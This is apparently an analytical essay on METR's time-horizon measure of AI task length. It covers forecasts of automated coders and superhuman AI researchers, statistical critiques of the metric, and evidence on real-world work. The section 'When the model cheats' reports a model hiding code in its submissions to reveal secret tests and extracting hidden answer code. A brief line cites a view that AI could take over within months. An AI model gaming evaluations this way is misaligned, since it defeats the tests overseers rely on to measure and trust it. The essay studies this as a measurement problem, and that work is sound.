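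Replying for the authors, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms of the model and its presentation, but still thought superexponential growth likely enough to deserve substantial weight, and that any forecast of this kind has to rely partly on judgement. That is a reasonable defence of including the superexponential curve in a range of possibilities. It doesn't answer titotal's point about the starting value, because a forecast that barely responds to current AI capabilities isn't really an extrapolation from them.

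In the AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, the forecasters estimate how the time horizon rises with effective compute instead of with the calendar date. They choose the horizon an automated coder would need, work out how much effective compute that implies, and forecast when a company will have that much. A slowdown in spending therefore delays the date, and a speedup in research from AI brings it forward.

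But the shape of the curve still has the largest effect on the forecast date. The model has a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which determines whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last, the same amount or more. Kwa reported in January 2026 that changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that forecasters have little data for setting it. Kokotajlo answered that the date could be even later, because the model also allows each doubling to become harder. When he assumed ordinary exponential growth and kept his own settings for everything else, the model gave 2035.

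By August the model's creators largely agreed with the criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be.

The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. They estimate how quickly this gain doubles and extend the trend until the gain matches what an automated coder would provide. This endpoint is easier to define because uplift measures an effect on the job itself. Converting a time horizon into a speedup is much harder. Kwa explains that researchers would need to know how long people spend instructing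 the AI, waiting for it, checking its work and writing code themselves. But uplift is also difficult to measure, and forecasters often have to rely on engineers' own reports of their speed.

### How past forecasts have done

Forecasts based on METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, were too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. From there, a seven-month doubling time gives about six hours for a model released in September 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives about 24. The measured horizon was around 40 hours. METR changed its tasks and statistical method between the two measurements, so the comparison isn't exact, but those changes would have to account for a sixfold difference for the seven-month trend to hold. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that the extrapolation he considered most important put month-long tasks in 2030.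 METR's latest doubling time would put them in spring 2027.

Greenblatt's forecast of two-week tasks, or 80 hours, around the start of 2028 was also too slow. One more doubling from the 40 hours reached in September 2026 would get there, and at the latest rate that would happen about a year earlier than he expected. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that fast growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November results show no sign of this yet, although there is another year for it to happen.

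Cotra has predicted both too much progress and too little. On 14 January 2026, she forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. The following month, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Cotra concluded that she had been much too conservative and raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

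By November the measured figure was about 40 hours, near the top of her January range and less than half her revised guess. A better model could still appear before the end of the year. But she made a large correction to her forecast after one very uncertain measurement, and so far the measured figure has been between her two forecasts. She also predicted that METR would struggle to build tasks hard enough to measure the best models, so part of the gap may come from the test.

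*AI 2027* erred in the other direction by predicting too much progress. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the scenario's superexponential curve required four hours by the end of the year. At the end of 2025, the newest models were still at about half an hour. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview then reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only months early. Since then the gap has grown again. The same curve puts the horizon at months of work by November 2026, while the ECI conversion that Naam uses implies about nine hours at 80%.

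In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, while most of their descriptions of the wider situation were on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. The figure depends partly on how they combine the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

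They then used the grade to shift the scenario's dates. When the scenario came out in April 2025, it put full automation of coding about 21 months away and superintelligence about 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so they wrote that at a steady 65% pace, the period from one to the other would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. Both estimates assume a constant pace. Before counting any speedup from AI doing research, they expected slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers to reduce the pace.

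A forecast's grade can also depend on flaws in the benchmark. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, but the best models scored about 75%. Some of the shortfall may have been due to the benchmark's faulty tests, because a model that passed every sound task and no others would score slightly below 85%.

### Where the dates stand now

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved later and then earlier since *AI 2027*. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. By April 2026 it was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasters had shortened their expected doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months, and cut the horizon they thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date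 forward by about six months, and it came from a changed judgement about the job rather than a new measurement of AI.

The latest change came from a different kind of evidence, an investigation METR published on 5 November 2026 into how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was about twice as fast as in previous years, mainly because of AI.

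Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's results, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

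The calculation begins with METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the twofold acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, which matches 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speedup that large by November a chance of less than 4%. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
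|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste (judgement about which research to pursue) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that AI company staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
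| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The forecasters who had done most to turn METR's time-horizon chart into dates now rely mainly on estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and none of these methods extends the chart directly. The results agree quite closely, but they aren't independent. Several use the same estimate of Anthropic's speedup, and others use figures that AI companies or their staff reported about themselves. The model's February date also moves later when the forecasters require its runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because growth between May and November is slower in those runs than in most of the others.

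The speedup itself is uncertain. METR's researchers would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. At 1.3, the same conversion gives a speedup from AI of only about 1.2. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so the low end of METR's range would give little reason to change his forecast. Outsiders can't check which end is more likely because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary. McCandlish also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

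Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, goes further than most and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

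Some forecasts made before METR's investigation predicted much later dates. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research and development a 15% chance by the start of 2029 and a 45% chance by the start of 2033. In February 2026, Cotra gave it about a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and thought it much more likely in the following three to five years.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI is already speeding up AI research, so that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is, dates in 2027 follow without anything else unexpected happening. If Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from more spending and from catching up with its competitors, extending it is much harder to justify. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

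Forecasters also disagree about which tasks to start from. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success on real four-to-eight-hour research tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. That rise is rapid, but 35% is well below what a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks would suggest. Naam estimates that AI's 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work is about 16 minutes, 33 times shorter than the ECI conversion implies. Starting from 16 minutes adds five doublings to any forecast, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate and almost three years at its original one. Naam thinks even that is too optimistic, because he finds the horizon growing more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

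## Is the task-length estimate sound?

Whether METR's estimate is right for its own tasks is a separate question from whether AI does as well at real work. Critics have objected to the human completion times, the people who supplied them, the shortage of long tasks and the formula for calculating time horizons. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, a forecast date shifts by only one doubling time, or 3.6 months at METR's latest rate. If the error grows with task length, the estimated growth rate is also wrong, and the forecast becomes less accurate the further it extends.

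### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that the vertical axis of METR's chart, which shows how long tasks take people, makes little sense. They praise the care METR took over its tasks. But the time a person needs depends on many things that may not matter to a machine, such as the length of a passage whose words they have to count. Songwriting has no obvious place on the axis, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. Marcus and Davis think one could choose a reasonable set of tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another that take 20 minutes, such that GPT-4 would get half of each set right. Its four-minute horizon would then depend entirely on which tasks METR had picked.

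Human time predicts AI success well on METR's tasks, but not everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a low correlation on video-understanding tasks, and questioned its own metric there. METR's Thomas Kwa gives a more awkward example from software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa doesn't know why.

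So Marcus and Davis are right that human time is not a general measure of difficulty. They are also partly right about GPT-4, because switching from TH1 to TH1.1 cut the horizon of its November 2023 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. But that is only a little over a twofold change, while their two imagined sets of tasks differ fortyfold. A trend can also be sound even if GPT-4's four minutes is inexact, as long as every model faces the same tasks and human time keeps predicting which ones it fails.

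### A flat stretch in the scale

Nguyen and Fithian looked for places where human time stops predicting difficulty. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks in TH1.1. Instead of METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, they let the data determine the shape:

log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

- α is the AI's ability.
- β is a slope that all the AIs share.
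- t is the human time for the task.
- f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and it can't go down as tasks get longer.

In their fuller model, a task can be harder or easier than its length suggests, and related tasks can share some of that difference. The model also accounts for repeated runs by one AI on one task, which tend to have the same result. If METR's runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%, so running an AI on the same task eight times gives much less information than testing it on eight different tasks.

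The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks in METR's suite are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Once a model can do three-minute tasks half the time, a small improvement takes its horizon most of the way to 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement because difficulty is rising again. Both jumps are tenfold, so they look the same on METR's chart.

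A flexible curve can always follow the data it was fitted to, so Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models did better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. The methods give nearly the same success curves for the strongest AIs.

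The best models crossed this flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, at about the time horizons began to grow faster, but it probably doesn't explain the faster growth. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each AI's ability, α, instead of its horizon, and after rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line formula seems to smooth over the flat stretch, which means that equal steps on its chart are roughly equal steps in ability. The match supports the shape of METR's trend, but it can't confirm how many months a doubling takes, because Nguyen and Fithian stretched the ability scale to fit METR's horizons.

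The estimates are explicitly not a challenge to the exponential growth, because none of them uses release dates. They also assume, without testing, that the tasks are representative and that METR measured the human times well enough. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate of the time.

### The people behind the times

In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin writes that he thinks the chart's worst problem is the times recorded for humans. He writes that the times for HCAST, the set that contains most of the longer tasks, came from 140 engineers whom METR had recruited mainly through its employees' professional network. The original research used 286 successful attempts, about three per task. Witkin argues that times from three people in the same social circle can't show how long software engineers in general need.

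METR looked for skilled professionals and doesn't claim to measure the average engineer. Kwa accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If METR's people are slower than some other group by the same factor on every task, switching groups would change every horizon by that factor but wouldn't change the doubling time.

The small number of people per task adds random error. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of the true length. By his figures, averaging three people's times narrows this to a factor of about 1.8. These errors partly cancel out across a couple of hundred tasks, and Kwa reports that adding random noise to the times made little difference to the original results.

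Witkin also objects that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly in a study of how long tasks take. But METR also paid a bonus to anyone who completed a task, equal to half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person got a further bonus at the full rate.

Someone paid $80 an hour for a task that lasts four hours on average earns $80 by spending an extra hour and $320 by being the fastest. Slowing down therefore earns them more only if it reduces their chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. People with little chance of being fastest had a reason to work slowly, unless they could start another paid task instead, but people with a good chance had a reason to hurry. Witkin shows that the incentives were badly designed, but not that the times are too long. If everyone did take 30% longer than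 necessary, correcting for it would delay a forecast by about six weeks at the latest growth rate.

Leaving out people's failed attempts lowers the estimated AI horizons, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

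Witkin also worries that models may have seen the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Of these, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Barry later recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of TH1.1 tasks that METR classes as public. The 50% horizons of most models changed by no more than 5% to 10%, so leaked answers don't appear to have produced the trend. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

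Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its runs on four of these problems, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. He suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

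### Noise at the top of the range

The blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that the leading models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company that improved its model on those topics could raise the model's horizon considerably, perhaps without meaning to.

METR added more long tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* already described the new suite as nearly saturated. A LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, criticized the wide confidence intervals and the shortage of long tasks. A commenter, apparently from METR, agreed that there were too few long tasks and said that Opus 4.6's real horizon was too long for METR to measure accurately. But the commenter defended comparisons between models, because much of the uncertainty comes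 from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, about 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or over a year of progress at METR's latest rate.

Small choices in the calculation also have large effects near the edge of the suite. For example, METR issued a correction in March 2026 because its software had penalized steep success curves too heavily. Such a penalty is a standard way to stop a fit from becoming too extreme, but this one was strong enough to make every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models, by up to 20% in recent cases, and tended to lower those of weak ones, so the trend was slightly too steep as well as too high.

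Barry found that the corrected formula can still lower a model's horizon when its results improve. When he changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the formula, a strong model should pass very short tasks almost every time, so a few careless failures make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve takes longer to drop to 50%, and METR has no tasks over 30 hours to show where it should drop. Other reasonable curves give Opus 4.6 a horizon up to 35% shorter.

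Barry was least sure about errors in the task lengths. Where METR relied on estimates instead of timing people, 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to include many overestimates, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky ones. One method of correcting for this would shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but Barry could not rule out anything from no change to 60%. When he made the correction and left out the public tasks, METR's usual formula gave a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

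That is less than half the published figure, though still inside the published interval. The correction would also lengthen the estimated doubling time, because it makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5. The published figures imply that the horizon doubled about every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 a year later. With the lower figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 143 days. Measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, the same change lengthens it only from 138 days to 163.

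### When the model cheats

Cheating has an even larger effect. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

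| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

None of these is a good measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, but nobody knows whether that is true. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes measures how well the model can exploit a faulty test. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or 16 months of progress at METR's latest rate.

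METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That seems a sensible way to assess one model, but because the judgment relied partly on the trend, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon can't count as evidence that the trend continued.

Cheating can also distort the slope in either direction. If newer models cheat more and METR catches them, its usual rule makes their estimated horizons too short whenever they could have succeeded honestly. If they get better at cheating without being caught, their estimated horizons will be too long.

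### Does an AI fail at a constant rate?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to predict a model's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon. Suppose that an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. Its chance of reaching the end then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, by half over each period of a fixed length. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task,

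p = 2^(−t/h)

The idea is appealing because a longer task gives an AI more chances to go wrong. For p to be 80%, t/h must be log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model. The table compares this prediction with METR's figures. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon from METR's fit | METR's 80% as a share of 50% |
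|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 231 minutes | about 70 minutes | 10% |

All four AI models are less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and the gap is widest for the two newest. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the AI fails early on some and can complete others every time. The tasks it gets through are mostly those that are easier for it, so its failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, even if the rate is constant within each task.

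Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from METR's formula, though. Careless failures on very short tasks raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon. When Barry counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, about a quarter of the new 50% horizon. He also tried giving every model the same slope, which makes the ratio between the two horizons the same for every model. This version predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's usual one, and it puts the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If this version is right, much of the gap's apparent widening since o3 is noise.

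Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. In the comments, a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with Moss's general approach to calculating these horizons.

If a job requires 80% reliability, Ord's ratio, which puts the 80% horizon at a third of the 50% horizon, adds 1.6 doublings to a forecast based on the 50% horizon, or about six months at the latest rate. A ratio of a fifth adds more than eight months, and the tenfold gap METR found with Opus 4.6 adds about a year. The two horizons still double equally fast as long as the ratio between them stays the same from model to model.

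### Which errors could change the slope

Kwa defends METR's growth rate mainly by pointing to the range of task lengths, which differ by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the true range would be about 12 doublings, and the doubling time would be only 8% longer. For the long-run trend, this is a good answer to most complaints about the human completion times.

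Errors in the longest time horizons affect estimates of recent growth more. The rise from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is only 5.3 doublings in 18 months, or one every 3.4 months. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is half the estimate, the doubling time becomes 4.2 months, and if it is a quarter, 5.5 months. Even then, the doubling time would be shorter than METR's original seven months, but much of the acceleration that led to such early recent forecasts would disappear.

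METR also knows least about the lengths of the long tasks. Tom Cunningham, Kwa's colleague, warned that if METR consistently misjudged them, it could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. Barry's work suggests that the longest estimates are too high, which would make real growth slower than it looks. ErnestScribbler describes a possible opposite bias, in which METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and real growth would be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

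The conversion from time to difficulty could change as well. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay nearly straight beyond the 30 hours that TH1.1 covered. If month-long tasks were barely harder for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement would raise the horizon sharply, as it can between 2 and 30 minutes. If they were much harder, the horizon would stall even as AI kept improving. TH2 extends into this range.

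Timing more people on long tasks would help with the biases that Cunningham and ErnestScribbler describe, although *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost more than a million dollars. Better timings would not stop models from cheating or make month-long tasks more alike.

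## Do the gains carry over to real work?

METR's researchers have warned since they first published the chart that its tasks differ from ordinary work. Both they and others have tried to measure how much the difference matters.

### What the test tasks leave out

METR's original research names five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin treats as an important weakness of the chart:

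- A program scores every task. This limits the form an answer can take and leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements.
- The AI works alone, with nobody to coordinate with or compete against.
- The AI rarely has to be careful with a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- Nothing in the surroundings changes much unless the AI changes it.

METR's tasks also come with full instructions. Lee points out that people in real workplaces often don't know at first what needs doing, change their goals along the way, and disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. For example, one eight-hour METR task is to make a trading program run 30 times faster. An engineer at a trading firm might first have to find out whether anybody needs the extra speed, and then make the change without breaking the version colleagues are using.

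*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* scores its longer tasks for "messiness" to see how much it matters. A task gets one point for each of 16 features that tend to make real work harder, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

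AI agents did worse on messy tasks than task length predicted, by about eight percentage points for each additional feature that made a task messy. If that trend continued from the average task to the least messy kind of research paper, the success rate would fall by 47 points, taking an agent working at its 50% horizon from 50% to about 3%. The relationship probably isn't linear over that range, but the effect is clearly large.

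When METR split its tasks into tidier and messier groups, agents did worse on the messier group but improved at a similar pace on both. This suggests that messiness delays AI progress rather than stopping it. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy, so the comparison can't show whether the same is true of work that would score 12 for messiness.

### Other kinds of work

In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine other benchmarks, using recorded or estimated human times. Time horizons differed more than a hundredfold between fields. In coding and scientific reasoning they were mostly an hour or more, but for operating a computer through its screen they were only about two minutes, possibly because the AI had poor tools. Horizons in competition maths had grown about 50-fold in a year, doubling roughly every two months. Tesla's self-driving software had improved only sixfold in three years,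 doubling roughly every 14 months.

Those horizons are now well out of date, but the spread in growth rates matters for anyone who extends METR's chart to the whole economy. Most of the fields improved exponentially, so software isn't an exception. But in a job that combines fast and slow fields, the slow ones limit progress unless someone splits the job into separate parts.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks taken from the US government's descriptions of occupations. People who do those jobs judged the results, giving over 17,000 ratings in total. The researchers estimate that on tasks that take a person three or four hours, AI produced acceptable work about 50% of the time in the spring of 2024 and about 65% in the summer of 2025. They project success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, though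 only at a minimally sufficient standard.

In the spring of 2024, the best models had horizons of only minutes on METR's tasks. On office work, AI started from a much higher level and then improved more gradually, across long and short tasks alike, so office work isn't simply a harder version of METR's suite. Some of the difference probably comes from how the work is judged, because a report can be passable with several faults, while a program with one fault may fail its test.

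### When somebody has to use the result

Even in software, AI can pass a test with code that people don't want. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review AI-written changes to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, attributes the rejections to poor code quality and violations of the projects' conventions.

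Maintainers also reject some human work, so METR had them review the original human fixes without knowing who wrote them, and adjusted the result for how often they rejected those. The figure of one half includes this adjustment. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only another hour's work. Benchmark scores also don't count the time a reviewer would spend writing those comments.

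In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how AI affects developers' time. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports this slowdown alongside six years of exponential growth in time horizons.

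The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The developers' tasks took about two hours on average, while the best models of the time had a 50% horizon of about one hour, measured on unfamiliar code that nobody had to maintain afterwards. An expert who already knows the code has less to gain from help and more reason to reject a clumsy solution. The developers also misjudged their own speed by around 40 percentage points, which is the more worrying result for forecasters who rely on engineers' own reports.

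METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. But between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. METR thought the true saving was likely larger. A trial that needs people to work without AI gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful, so METR decided to change the design.

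### Work that calls for judgement

Kinniment and colleagues added several judgement tasks in TH2. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

People did better than the models at judging the arguments. On the evaluations, Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and those of a year earlier clearly below it. These descriptions don't quite agree, but presumably the best designs were almost good enough for a researcher to use. The models had still improved within a year on a task that depends on judgement.

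Their improvement can't be expressed as a doubling time, METR's usual measure, because the results show only that they went from clearly below a standard to roughly at it. The standard also depends on the judgment of a handful of researchers. Matt Putz, one of the researchers on the report, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

There is also reason to expect judgement to lag, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer at once, as it can in coding and maths. A developer training a model to choose good research directions may wait months to learn whether a choice was good, and even then might not be sure. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative tasks, wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

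But work with an automatic score still needs good ideas, as another METR experiment shows. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains how METR used the contest to compare the returns on money spent on AI and on people. METR calls the budget at which both achieve the same improvement the "expenditure horizon". AI achieves more than people for the same money on budgets below that level, and less on budgets above it.

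METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make the training 1% faster, or roughly $2,500 of work at $150 an hour. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimate, spending $10,000 on people would have made it about 4% faster. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

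The human cost is very uncertain, since METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on a language model's estimates. The models in the experiment are also no longer the best. Still, the AI systems found some improvements cheaply and then ran short of good ideas. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. People also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so part of the skill is deciding what to try next.

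OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness, with signs that it is shrinking. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), its pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of a model's training, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts rely on a few people remembering where their ideas came from, which is hard even when everyone in the conversation is human.

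### What the companies' own records show

The closest thing to a time-horizon chart for real work comes from OpenAI, which on 18 November 2026 published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

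Results differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines figures from the same report, as given by TechRadar (*OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*), Infobae, and a Russian news report (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

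| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The lowest figure is for a kind of programming, the field where AI does best on benchmarks. Code that serves a model to customers has to fit into a large existing system and keep working, and METR's tasks seldom require either.

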